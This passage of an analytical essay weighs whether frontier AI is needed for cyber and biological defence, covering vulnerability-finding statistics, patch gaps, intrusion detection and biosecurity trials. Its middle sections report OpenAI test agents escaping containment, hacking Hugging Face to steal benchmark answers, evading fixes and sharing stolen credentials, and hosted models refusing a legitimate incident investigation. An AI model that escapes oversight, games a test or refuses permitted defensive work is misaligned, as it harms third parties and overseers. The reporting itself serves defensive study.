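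Duplicates in the ledger may be another sign of overlap. The ledger had two in early September (Patrick Garrity, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026) and more than 1,600 by 2 November (Garrity, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings*, VulnCheck, 2026). Garrity thinks that the longer a finding waits, the more likely somebody else is to find and fix the flaw first. Some of the duplicates could instead be flaws that Claude reported twice, so the count is at best a rough guide to how often separate searchers find the same flaw.

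Test scores also suggest that different models increasingly find the same flaws. Language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026, according to Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026). If two models each find 85% of the flaws in a test, the flaws they both find must make up at least 70% of the total. Flaws that nobody has found yet are probably harder to find on average than those in a test, so the overlap in real software could be smaller.

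Anthropic says that many generally available models can find large numbers of flaws, though they miss the most sophisticated ones. In the three weeks after Anthropic launched a tool for business customers, those customers used one such model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. A company that hasn't yet searched its code with an ordinary model can therefore find many flaws to fix without access to the best one. Companies that have already searched their code this way, such as browser makers, have more to gain from a better model.

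### Checking what the models find

Anthropic publishes running totals for its search of open-source software, whose code anyone can read. Most of these totals start from candidates. *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. By early October Claude had produced over 29,000 candidates, and people had reviewed about 6,000. Anthropic called this human review its bottleneck. By 2 November the number of candidates had risen to 37,966.

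Most of the candidates checked so far were real flaws, but Claude often overrated their severity. By May, reviewers, mostly from outside security firms, had examined 1,752 candidates that Mythos Preview considered high or critical. They confirmed 1,587 (90.6%) as real flaws, but only 1,094 as high or critical. By November the share of real flaws had risen to 94.2%. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that this figure covers only the 6,376 findings that outside firms had checked, about 17% of the total. It also counts as valid both duplicates and flaws that the maintainers (the people who look after a project's code) decline to fix.

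False alarms and exaggerated warnings take up a lot of maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, received five "confirmed" findings from Mythos. After hours of checking, he was left with one low-severity flaw. According to VulnCheck, curl later rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's open-source scanner, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess the other nine. By October Anthropic had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to projects that had asked to receive them that way. The projects' maintainers, many of them volunteers, have to check these reports themselves.

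A better model could help each maintainer get through more real flaws in a day by judging severity more accurately and raising fewer false alarms. Using existing models more carefully might achieve much of the same benefit. Cornelißen runs a small AI-assisted search called KIberschutz, in which someone confirms every finding and attaches evidence before a maintainer sees it. It has reported 120 flaws in 15 projects, and maintainers have fixed 80% of them. He thinks the checking, rather than the model, explains the difference from mass reporting. His sample is small, and he is describing his own project, but a high rate of repair evidently doesn't require Mythos.

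### How many flaws got fixed

Nobody outside Project Glasswing can tell how many of the first 10,000 serious flaws have been fixed. Partners such as Microsoft and Cisco repair their own products without reporting each fix to Anthropic's public dashboard. Outsiders can track only the flaws in open-source software, and developers have fixed few of those.

As of 22 May, Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to 281 projects and knew of fixes for 97, according to *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026). On 2 November, the dashboard listed 5,087 reported flaws in 680 projects, with fixes for 629 (Anthropic, 2026). The share with a known fix had doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one had tripled from about 1,500 to nearly 4,500.

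Between those two dates, Anthropic reported about 150 flaws a week and maintainers fixed about 23. At that pace, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the existing reports, even if Claude never found another flaw. The true backlog is probably smaller, because some of the unchecked reports are wrong and some projects fix flaws without announcing it. But a better model for finding flaws would be these projects' most urgent need only if the backlog were many times smaller.

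A lower count of fixes has had more publicity. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, reports VulnCheck's finding that the project had led to only 217 fixes in seven months. Cornelißen explains that 217 is the number of entries marked "fixed" in Anthropic's ledger, while 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they answered Anthropic's report. The larger number is a better guide to how much safer the software has become. VulnCheck may gain customers from a critical story, as Cornelißen also notes, but its complaint that flaws are being found faster than they are fixed holds with either number.

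In May, Anthropic gave three reasons why maintainers had fixed only 75 of the 530 serious flaws reported to them. Many reports were still within the 90 days that developers usually get before a flaw becomes public, Anthropic was probably unaware of some fixes, and maintainers were so overloaded that some had asked it to send reports more slowly. By November the first reason explained much less, because the 90 days had run out for everything reported before August. A serious flaw took two weeks to patch on average, so small projects probably lack people to do the work.

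Companies that own their code have done better. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws, and Oracle patched 1,449 in its July 2026 update, a record for the company, according to Carrier Management (2026). By late July the US government's database of software flaws had recorded 45,207 for the year, close to the record total for all of 2025. Large vendors employ engineers to handle this many flaws, but their products often contain open-source components that a few volunteers maintain.

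### When the same model attacks and defends

AI can also write fixes, so better models might eventually clear the backlog of unfixed flaws as well as add to it. *Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2025) tested attack and repair side by side in 23 matches on the training platform Hack The Box.

Two teams received identical vulnerable machines, and each team had one AI agent to attack the other's machine and one to defend its own. All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4, and each match lasted 15 minutes.

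The defending agent patched at least one flaw in 25 of 46 cases (54.3%), while the attacking agent got into the other machine in 13 (28.3%). That difference was statistically significant, but a real defender also has to keep the service running. The defending agent patched a flaw without any loss of service in only 11 cases (23.9%), and in seven (15.2%) it also kept the attacker out. Under these two stricter definitions of successful defence, the difference between attack and defence was not statistically significant.

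This is weak evidence of parity, because 13 successes against seven is a large difference and a sample of 46 is too small to show whether it was luck. The rules also helped the defenders in one respect, by giving them full control of their machines while the attackers got only a network address. Claude Sonnet 4 is now an old model. The agents ran on software from Alias Robotics, where some of the researchers work.

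The more useful result is that 14 of the 25 defending teams that patched a flaw had some interruption in service, though the patch did not always cause it. Twelve matches ended in draws, and only three of the 11 wins came from breaking into the other machine and capturing its hidden files. Uptime decided the other eight. Lost service would matter far more in a hospital than in these matches. A model that repaired software more reliably would help defenders a great deal, even if it found no more flaws than today's models.

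### Between the fix and the update

Even a good fix leaves users exposed until it reaches them, a period called the patch gap. Ament and colleagues at Epoch AI tested how well GLM-5.3 could exploit this gap. They imitated an unsophisticated hacker with limited resources, giving the model up to 48 hours per browser version and only the information that was public when that version came out.

GLM-5.3 produced a working attack on each of the six Firefox versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing power, and the fastest took 12 hours. The whole project cost more than $100,000, including preliminary tests and a realistic offline copy of the environment, so an attacker starting from scratch would pay more than $1,000 for the first success. The team had described the work as a security exercise, and neither Z.ai nor any other company serving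 the model blocked it.

The same approach failed against Google Chrome, where the team also spent around $100,000 on computing power. They don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, because better instructions or a stronger free model might succeed. They also make no claim about how free models affect the overall balance between attackers and defenders.

Being better at finding flaws would not have closed the patch gap, because Mozilla already knew about those flaws and had written the fixes. Ament and colleagues recommend that developers keep fixes private until they are ready to release them, and that they release them faster. Firefox and Chrome now update every week. But if a fix becomes public the day after a weekly release, users wait six days for the next one, and GLM-5.3 needed less than two days. Changing the release process would help whether or not anyone trains a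 better model.

The experiment also gives some support to the case for a lead. The attacks on the most recent versions relied on a second flaw that nobody had published, which the team reported and Mozilla fixed on 27 October. A free model found this flaw even though Mozilla had searched Firefox with Mythos Preview months earlier. The earlier search may have missed it, or newer code may have introduced it. If the search missed it, a stronger model might have found it first, but so might another search with a model like GLM-5.3.

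Vendors that keep their source code secret have some protection from this kind of attack, though it may not last. Anthropic has shown that Mythos can work out what a Windows update fixes from the compiled program alone. Ament and colleagues have not tested open-weight models on that task, but they expect the threat to grow as those models improve.

### What happened in "Black October"

In October 2026, security staff faced an unusual number of flaws and break-ins at once. Grams IT's *Black October 2026* (2026) traces the name "Black October" to 22 October, after an account on X listed ten incidents from 48 hours. The list mixed newly discovered flaws with attacks. The Daily Dot's *Is AI Making Cyberattacks Harder To Stop?* (2026) points out that the disclosure of a flaw doesn't mean anyone has used it.

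The two most prominent flaws were in PHP, the programming language behind an estimated 70% of websites. *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’* (Lake, 2026) reports that the flaws were about ten years old and that researchers found them with the help of AI models. As of 21 October, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had seen no attacks that used them. Two days later, *Supply chain attack lets ransomware group inside 40+ shipping companies* (Cimpanu, 2026) reported that attacks were starting. On 26 October, CISA confirmed this and gave civilian federal agencies three days to fix their systems.

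Defenders seem to have discovered the PHP flaws first, and they had an update ready, but attackers still used the flaws against people who had not installed it. Junfeng Yang, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told Lake that AI had made old flaws easier to find and exploit but had not sped up defence. He thought the imbalance might be temporary, because AI could one day install urgent fixes automatically without interrupting a website. CISA's notice shows that attackers used the flaws, but not how many websites they broke into.

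More is known about the harm from two other incidents. In one, attackers misused the login credentials of ConnectWise's cloud backup service to get into its customers' Microsoft 365 accounts. Microsoft blamed Storm-0940, a Chinese group that was using ARTEX, an AI tool for security testing. *China APT Uses AI Pentest Tool Artex in ConnectWise Attacks* (Arghire, 2026) reports that the attackers targeted hundreds of organisations and gained privileged access to some of them. According to Grams IT, the attackers tried to log in to more than 2,250 organisations' accounts, at up to 2,900 attempts a minute, and the security firm Huntress found at least 162 compromised among its own customers. There is no official total.

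A ransomware group called n0n broke into a company that provides IT services to the shipping industry. From there it reached more than 40 port authorities and shipping companies, and it listed them all on its leak site on 12 October.

In both cases the attackers got in through a supplier the victims trusted. A second login step didn't stop the ConnectWise attackers, because they were using a program's identity rather than a person's. Searching the victims' own code for flaws wouldn't have stopped them either. Tighter limits on what the backup service could do, or quicker detection of its strange behaviour, might have stopped them.

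Other incidents on the lists had little to do with AI or with October. An Indian company had mistakenly issued eight digital certificates with keys so weak that anyone could reconstruct them. Attackers had tampered with the update servers of AOMEI, a maker of backup software, between April and July, and researchers reported it later.

Grams IT compared monthly figures for 2025 and 2026 and concluded that the number of flaws in October was exceptional, but the number attackers used was not. The post appeared on 24 October, so it doesn't cover the end of the month, including CISA's confirmation of the PHP attacks on 26 October. Its conclusion fits Lambert's distinction between flaws and harm, but it doesn't show that the danger has passed, because attackers can keep using a flaw for years after it is disclosed.

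### Old flaws that nobody has patched

In November CISA added flaws in Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave products to its list of flaws that attackers are exploiting. Patches were already available (The Hacker News, *Cisco BroadWorks and Openwave Flaws Actively Exploited Despite Available Patches*, 2026), and federal agencies had until 24 November to install them. Attacks like these don't require finding new flaws, and neither did the Equifax breach or the Rhysida affiliate's successful break-ins.

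Garrity identified 442 publicly catalogued flaws that Anthropic had found, and attackers had exploited only two of them. He takes this as a sign that the danger was exaggerated. It could also mean that developers fixed the flaws in time, or that attackers had easier ways in. The count excludes flaws that Anthropic and its partners have not made public, so it can't show how useful those would be to an attacker.

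A hospital that is months behind on updates would improve its security fastest by installing them, and it doesn't need a better model to find out which ones exist. But installing every update immediately is also risky. Grams IT argues that Microsoft's recent updates have been so faulty that patching Windows faster is currently the wrong remedy. The hospital's two IT staff have to test each update on systems that doctors are using and decide whether a broken update or a break-in is the greater danger that week. AI could help by testing updates overnight on a copy of the hospital's systems. Reliability and a good copy would probably matter more for this than a six-month lead over the attackers' model.

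## Detecting intrusions and misuse of AI

A hospital that can't install every update in time may still avoid the worst harm if it notices an intruder before they encrypt the patient records. Its staff can see what happens on their own systems, such as a login at an odd hour or a server that suddenly sends out a lot of data. The company whose model the attacker is using can read the attacker's requests but usually can't see the hospital's network, and it has to work out whether its customer is a criminal or a hired tester. Detecting an intrusion and detecting misuse of a model depend on different information, so a better model could help with one without helping much with the other.

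### The attack on Hugging Face

The best-documented case of a victim investigating an AI intrusion is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's escaped agents. OpenAI was measuring the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model on a set of tasks called ExploitGym, with the usual safeguards switched off. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might store the answers and went looking for them there. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that about 700 agents joined the attack. According to Hugging Face's own summary, reproduced in Schneier (2026), *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, investigators recovered about 17,600 of the agents' actions from 9 to 13 July.

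The attack started slowly and then sped up, from 1,135 actions on 10 July to 7,677 on Saturday 11 July, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026), a summary by an IT company. That Saturday the agents ran their first command on one of Hugging Face's production servers. In under 13 hours they had administrator-level control over several groups of machines, according to OpenAI's August technical report. One shared account made this much easier because somebody had mistakenly given it full administrator rights. The agents took their last recorded action on Monday, after the security team cut off network access. They had reached five datasets that held test solutions or related files.

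Several of Hugging Face's security systems raised alerts during the attack. Rob T. Lee, who helped write a post-mortem of the incident, explains in an article for SANS, a security training organisation, that each of the early probes looked too minor to escalate. According to noze, Hugging Face acknowledges in its detailed timeline that its systems neither connected the alerts nor raised their severity during the attack. Hugging Face's first public statement, *Security incident disclosure* (2026), instead reports that language models sorting through security alerts connected the signals and so revealed the break-in. Both accounts could be true if the models made the connection only after the agents were deep inside the network. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend was part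 of the problem.

### Analysing the attack with a free model

Once the responders knew about the intruder, they had to find out what it had touched. Forlini (2026) reports in *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* that Anthropic's closed models Opus and Fable refused much of this work. The logs were full of real attack commands, and the safeguards could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone launching one.

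The team instead used analysis agents built on GLM-5.2, which it ran on its own machines. The agents went through more than 17,000 recorded events, reconstructed the timeline and listed the passwords and keys that the intruder had used. This took hours instead of the usual days. The model also helped decode data that the intruder had scrambled. According to noze, a simple search of the logs had found only a quarter of the stolen secrets that decoding revealed. Because the model ran locally, the analysis did not send any of the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

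GLM-5.2 was good enough for this investigation, even though it was several months behind the closed frontier at hacking and the attack involved a research model that OpenAI (2026) described in July as more capable than GPT-5.6 Sol. The investigators could use a weaker model because they had the logs, controlled the servers and were studying an attack that had already happened.

But the analysis didn't keep the intruder out, because GLM-5.2 read the logs only after the agents had taken what they were after. The case also offers no comparison with an unrestricted frontier model, which might have worked faster or found more. And it gives little evidence about which model is needed to detect an intrusion. Forlini (2026), in *Hugging Face says it resorted to a Chinese AI model*, says that GLM-5.2 helped to detect the attack. But in its own statement, Hugging Face credits GLM-5.2 only with the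 later analysis and doesn't name the model that sorted the alerts.

It is also only one case, at a company that works with AI models every day. A hospital with two IT staff would struggle to set up a large model during an attack. Lee advises security teams to test an open-weight model before they need one.

David Sacks, formerly the Trump administration's AI adviser, took the case as proof that safeguards on American models had "actually impaired defensive security". Hugging Face was more careful, saying that the experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models. But its chief executive, Clem Delangue, whose business depends on open models, told Forlini that closed ones were dangerous to rely on during an attack. The delay came from a lack of permission rather than capability, and OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to its trusted-access programme.

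### OpenAI's missed warnings

OpenAI had stronger models than Hugging Face but was slower to understand what was happening. According to OpenAI's technical report, a monitoring tool warned on 27 June that something was scanning the company's research network. Staff traced the activity to an ExploitGym test and found that agents were leaving one another messages in a software store. They decided the test could continue.

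On 5 July, after the software store had crashed, staff discovered that agents had taken administrator control of it. They closed the routes they knew about and restarted the tests on 7 July. The agents were back on the internet the next day. OpenAI's next relevant alert came on 19 July, six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended, and concerned different activity. Staff did not connect their agents with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to notice or act on several warnings.

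OpenAI says that the monitoring it uses for its public products would have recognised the agents' behaviour as unsafe, but that monitoring was not running during the tests. If OpenAI is right, it already had a good enough detector in June and needed to switch it on. A more capable detector would not have helped unless somebody acted on its warnings.

Some useful detection doesn't need a language model. Elastic, which sells security software, says its standard rules already cover the types of behaviour that occurred at each stage of this attack. But Elastic said this after the attack, and Hugging Face had alerts too. Lee's suggestion of decoys may be more helpful. A company can place fake passwords, accounts and servers around its network. Legitimate users have no reason to touch them, so an alert from a decoy is much harder to dismiss than one about an odd login. Lee thinks AI agents have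 trouble telling decoys from real targets. That could change as agents improve, but an agent that fell for even one good decoy would still trigger an alert.

### The race between detection and attack

Speed matters at least as much as the quality of the model, and Lohn (2025), in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, gives a simple way to think about it. An intruder has to get past *n* defences in turn, each of which takes a time *τ* to defeat. While the intruder is working, the defender detects intruders at a rate *λ*. The chance of getting past one defence unnoticed is *e*^(−*λτ*), and the chance of getting past all of them is *e*^(−*λτn*). If there are *N* independent attacks, the chance that at least one succeeds is

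*L* = 1 − (1 − *e*^(−*λτn*))^*N*

Suppose a hospital takes 12 hours on average to notice an intruder, and the intruder needs 12 hours to defeat each defence. Then *λτ* is 1, and a single attack on five defences succeeds about 0.7% of the time. If AI lets the intruder defeat each defence in three hours, *λτ* falls to 0.25 and the attack succeeds 29% of the time. If the hospital also cuts its detection time to three hours, the chance goes back to 0.7%.

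Faster attackers can also try more often, but relatively few extra defences offset the additional attempts. Lohn calculates that when *λτ* is 1, about 20 defences are enough to keep the chance of any breach at 0.1% against millions of attacks. By the same formula, a million attacks require 21 defences and a trillion require only 35. Falling behind on speed matters much more. If *λτ* drops to 0.5, the hospital needs 42 defences against the same million attacks.

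The formula doesn't require the defender to have a better model than the attacker. The defender has to keep up, which it might do by adopting the same free model as quickly as the attacker does. The defender can also increase *τ* without AI. Lohn mentions requiring a person to approve risky actions, limiting the speed of data transfers and locking accounts after failed logins. He also notes that attackers often work slowly to avoid setting off alarms.

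Recent attacks suggest that *τ* can be very short. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group that used Claude and went from one stolen developer key to full control of a company's cloud systems in roughly three hours. Against an attack this fast, the choice of model hardly matters if the company's alerts go unread over a weekend.

The same report describes a suspected Russian state group that used AI to check whether security products had recognised its malware, and to rebuild it when they had. Anthropic thinks this lets capable attackers, at least in theory, change their tools faster than defenders can write new detections. That mostly threatens detectors that look for known files. The group still had to do things like copy whole mailboxes, which a defender may notice whatever software the intruder uses. A better model might help here by recognising suspicious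 behaviour that nobody has written a rule for.

Lohn's formula is optimistic because it treats the defences as independent. At Hugging Face, one badly configured account gave access to several groups of machines, so defences that looked separate failed together. The detection rate also isn't constant if nobody is watching at weekends.

Lohn also models attackers who learn from their failures. He imagines 15 defences that each take about 20 attempts to break, with a 5% chance of detection on every attempt. The chance that any of 100,000 attackers gets through unnoticed is then just under 5%. Doubling the detection chance to 10% reduces the chance of an unnoticed break-in to about one in 100 million. This model assumes that attackers don't share what they learn, but OpenAI's agents posted stolen passwords and working techniques on a common message board. Many agents under one operator could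 do the same, so defenders' real odds may be worse than Lohn calculates.

### Whether better models make better investigators

An intruder and an investigator may not benefit equally from extra computing power. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) tested models on both attack and defence under similar spending limits. The attack tasks were 39 challenges in which the model had to get past some protection to find a hidden piece of text. The defence tasks were 31 questions about two incidents at a fictional company, a defaced website and a ransomware infection. The model had to search the incident logs for answers, and it could pay for outside information such as the history of a web address.

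Kassianik and colleagues then measured how much each model improved when it could spend more than $0.80 on a task. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 18.8 percentage points on attack and 2.6 on defence. DeepSeek V4 Flash, a cheap open-weight model, gained 10.3 points on attack and nothing on defence. They conclude that extra computing tends to help attackers more, because it gives them more attempts and more chances to recover from a false start. An investigator who has missed the important clue often spends the extra money searching in the wrong place.

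GPT-5.5 showed the opposite pattern, gaining 2.6 points on attack and 6.9 on defence. The difference is probably partly due to how much room each model had to improve. GPT-5.5 had already solved 91.5% of the attack challenges for under $0.80, and Opus 4.8 had already earned 91.3% of the points on defence. DeepSeek's result is more convincing because it had plenty of room to improve. When the researchers doubled its spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 per question, its defence score rose from 73.0% to 73.9%.

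If this pattern holds in real investigations, it is fairly good news for the hospital, which couldn't afford much extra computing. But a better model did help. Opus 4.8 ended with 93.9% on defence and GLM-5.2 with 68.2%, though their attack scores were close, at 76.2% and 73.5%. This is some of the best evidence that investigators benefit from a stronger model, perhaps more than attackers do.

The results don't clearly favour closed models, though. Kimi K3, another free model, scored 87.1% on defence, ahead of GPT-5.5 at 81.0%. Some scores may also reflect memory, because the logs and questions have been public for years. Opus 4.8 earned half of the points from the questions alone, without the logs. Claude Fable 5 earned 14.6% that way and 88.4% with the logs, so its result is better evidence of real skill.

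The models seldom refused to investigate. Fable 5 refused every attack challenge but raised objections in only 5 of 93 attempts at the defence questions. Hugging Face may have had more trouble because its logs contained so many working attack commands. If so, investigators of serious attacks would face refusals more often than this test suggests.

### What an AI provider can see

A provider can sometimes stop an attack before it reaches a victim, because the attacker has to tell the model what to do. That didn't happen with the young man in Addis Ababa. His more than 1,000 sessions produced only ten policy flags, nine of them from Opus 4.5.

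Those numbers come from OALABS Research's *Captured Logs Reveal Hackers Using Claude and Codex to Breach Companies*, which examined files he had left on a hijacked server. They cover only the flags in his own logs, so Anthropic and OpenAI may have noticed more. They also don't show that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 was more lenient, since he used it much less. His copy of Claude had belonged to a software developer and came with months of ordinary work on websites, so to Anthropic he may have looked like an established customer who had taken up security testing. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) adds that he had several other stolen copies.

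Uren thinks the models lacked context, which seems right for most single requests. Whether someone has permission to test a company's server depends on a contract that the model can't see, however capable it is. In a note in the OALABS report, an editor doubts that even people can reliably tell legitimate testing from hacking.

Taken together, however, the sessions contained fairly strong clues that, as at Hugging Face, nobody had connected. In one session, the man asked Claude to estimate what ransom he could get for data stolen from several companies, and Claude ranked the companies in a report called "Goldmine". A hired tester has little use for such a ranking. A monitor that compared sessions might have flagged the activity as suspicious, and this probably wouldn't have required a better model than Opus 4.5.

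The filters were already flagging honest users, including the OALABS researchers, who set off several policy warnings while using Claude to build a tool for reading the hacker's logs. Providers could ask customers for evidence of who they are and what work they have agreed to do, instead of tightening the filters. This evidence would supply some of the missing context.

Providers catch some serious attackers. In November 2025 Anthropic reported on a suspected state-sponsored campaign that used AI to carry out attacks autonomously. By September 2026 it had found every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to lone individuals, using AI this way. It says it disrupted every operation it describes, but some had already gone on for a while. One group used a stolen Claude key for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

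All the hackers in the September report used Haiku, Sonnet or Opus models, and Anthropic found no hacking with Fable or Mythos. Anthropic attributes this partly to the safeguards on those two models. The attackers may also not have needed a stronger model, or Anthropic may have missed some cases. Reports like this can't rule out missed cases because they cover only the misuse that the provider noticed.

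OpenAI's bans in October 2026 show what a provider can learn that others can't. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* describes one Russian and one Iranian propaganda campaign. The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America and used ChatGPT to help make fake leaked documents. They also used it to write progress reports for their superiors, according to *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026). These reports helped OpenAI link Russia to campaigns that nobody had publicly attributed to it. Someone who saw only the research centre's website would have had much less evidence.

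### Models that nobody monitors

If the Russian operators had written those reports with a free model on their own computers, neither OpenAI nor the model's developer would have had anything to read or an account to ban. The same kind of privacy protected Hugging Face's passwords during its investigation.

Many attackers still use closed models. Cisco Talos' *Keep going bro, you've got this* is based on AI logs that hackers accidentally left exposed, and Axios' *Hackers' AI chat logs reveal evolving tactics* (2026) reports that hackers of all skill levels were using mostly closed models. But the researchers collected logs from programs such as Claude Code, Codex and Gemini, which mainly run closed models, so they were less likely to find attackers who used open-weight models. Careful attackers are also less likely to leave their logs exposed.

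Investigations are also harder without the provider's records. When Hugging Face announced the break-in on 16 July, it didn't know which model was responsible. It learned this four days later, after OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that their agents had stored elsewhere, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them. If the agents had been running on GLM-5.2 on privately operated servers, Hugging Face would have had no model provider to compare evidence with.

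Other organisations can still detect what an attacker does, whichever model the attacker uses. Victims can watch their networks. Platforms can watch for unusual account use; OpenAI's agents used accounts on four services other than Hugging Face during the attack. Suppliers can watch their connections into customers' systems. Spotting the flood of login attempts in October's ConnectWise attack, for example, would not require a frontier model. Companies that sell synthetic DNA can also check an order without knowing which model helped to design it.

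These organisations usually see an attack later than an AI provider could, because they can't see the planning. Each may also see only part of the attack. They would benefit from sharing warnings quickly and having someone on duty to act on them. They could still do both if frontier training halted, but they would miss any improvement a future model might bring in telling real warnings from false ones.

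### AI-made text, images and fraud

A detector of AI-made text or pictures doesn't have to be as capable as the model that made them. It needs some consistent difference between what models produce and what people produce, and a small program can be enough to detect it. If no difference remains, even the best model can't tell from the content alone, so better generators may defeat weak and strong detectors alike.

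A detector that sounds accurate can also be wrong about most of the posts it flags when few posts are AI-made. Suppose a platform checks a million posts, of which 10,000 are AI-made, with a detector that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It will flag 9,500 AI-made posts and 19,800 written by people, so about two thirds of its flags will be false.

Detecting AI-written text may not reveal the deception. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), much of what the Russian research centre published was original work by local employees who apparently did not know whom they were working for. Even a perfect AI detector would not have flagged that work. The Iranian campaign placed nearly 100 articles under the names of seven invented journalists, as The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted*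 (2026) reports. An editor could have caught that by checking whether the journalists existed.

Fraud is similar. If someone phones a bank in a customer's voice and asks to move that customer's savings, the bank can call back on the number it already has. That works whether the voice came from a frontier model, a free one or a human impersonator.

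## Biological defence and what limits it

Some biological defences work whatever the attacker used. A well-fitting mask stops most of a virus even if nobody has identified it yet, whereas a vaccine has to match the pathogen and takes months to reach people. Biological attackers also have to do laboratory work to make a virus, and so far models mostly provide advice about that, whereas a criminal with a downloaded model can attack a hospital's computers from a laptop.

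### Novices in the laboratory

Bengio and colleagues report that several AI companies added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because they could not rule out through testing that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. Most published studies with human participants had tested only planning and looking up information. The few laboratory studies had ten or fewer participants, or covered only short tasks.

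*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a much larger trial. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, worked in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Of these, 77 chosen at random could use the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which ran without the safety classifiers that normally block some questions. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. Everyone worked alone on five tasks that together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence, with a harmless virus as a stand-in.

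Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three central tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). People with AI did better at growing cells (68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3%), though the difference fell just short of statistical significance. They also tended to get further before they got stuck, and their completion rate was higher on 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimate that AI made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely. The plausible range is 0.74, which would mean that AI made success less likely, to 2.62.

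So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Experts and experienced forecasters had expected 12% to finish without AI and 27% with it. At the actual rates, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing, so it is better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one.

The models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. The trial also left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, which a real attacker would have to do. However, the models are now well over a year old, and Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst case. *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026), from the Washington security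 organisation Nuclear Threat Initiative, still described the gap between what AI can do on a computer and the physical work of a laboratory as a significant constraint.

Trained biologists may gain more from AI than novices do. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* points out that experts can use AI agents to try out far more designs than before. Three biologists at SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, questioned GPT-5.5 for about 22 hours. They thought its refusals would limit the help it gave novices, but that it could still help experienced people plan. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial that measures how much models help experts.

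### What free models can do in biology

The best models have outscored human experts on written tests. The Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories. *AIs are expert level at many virology skills* reported in 2025 that expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialities, while OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% overall. By April 2026 GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% and outperformed every expert who had taken the test. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, GPT-5.6 Sol beat all earlier models on three of SecureBio's four knowledge tests.

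These scores are weak evidence of what a novice could achieve. In the laboratory trial, people who could use o3, which had outscored most virologists, finished no more often than people without AI. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) adds that some models' training data may have included similar questions, and that models can solve some tests on genetic sequences by using simple clues, such as a sequence's length.

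All the models in those comparisons are closed. No one seems to have published an estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in biology, comparable to AISI's for hacking. The hacking lag is a poor guide to biology because a computer can grade thousands of attempted exploits in the time one laboratory experiment takes. Measured lags for other skills are mostly under ten months. If the lag in biology is similar, today's open-weight models are probably at least as good as the closed ones in the 2025 trial. The trial would then be a rough guide to what a novice could do with a slightly older open-weight model, but not with the best one.

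Reflection released its open-weight model Beam in November 2026. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) rates the model's effect on biological weapons as "Limited" and reports that Beam refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests of all kinds. The rating is Reflection's own, and users can remove the refusals with further training.

Some of the best specialised models for designing proteins are already free to download, so defenders can hardly have a long lead over attackers in that skill. RFdiffusion3, which the University of Washington released as open-source software in December 2025, works about ten times faster than the previous version, according to NTI. Some developers leave risky data out when they train such models, but GovAI warns that language models may help users get round that. NTI still expects the gap between free and private tools to grow, because good biological data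 is scarce.

### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

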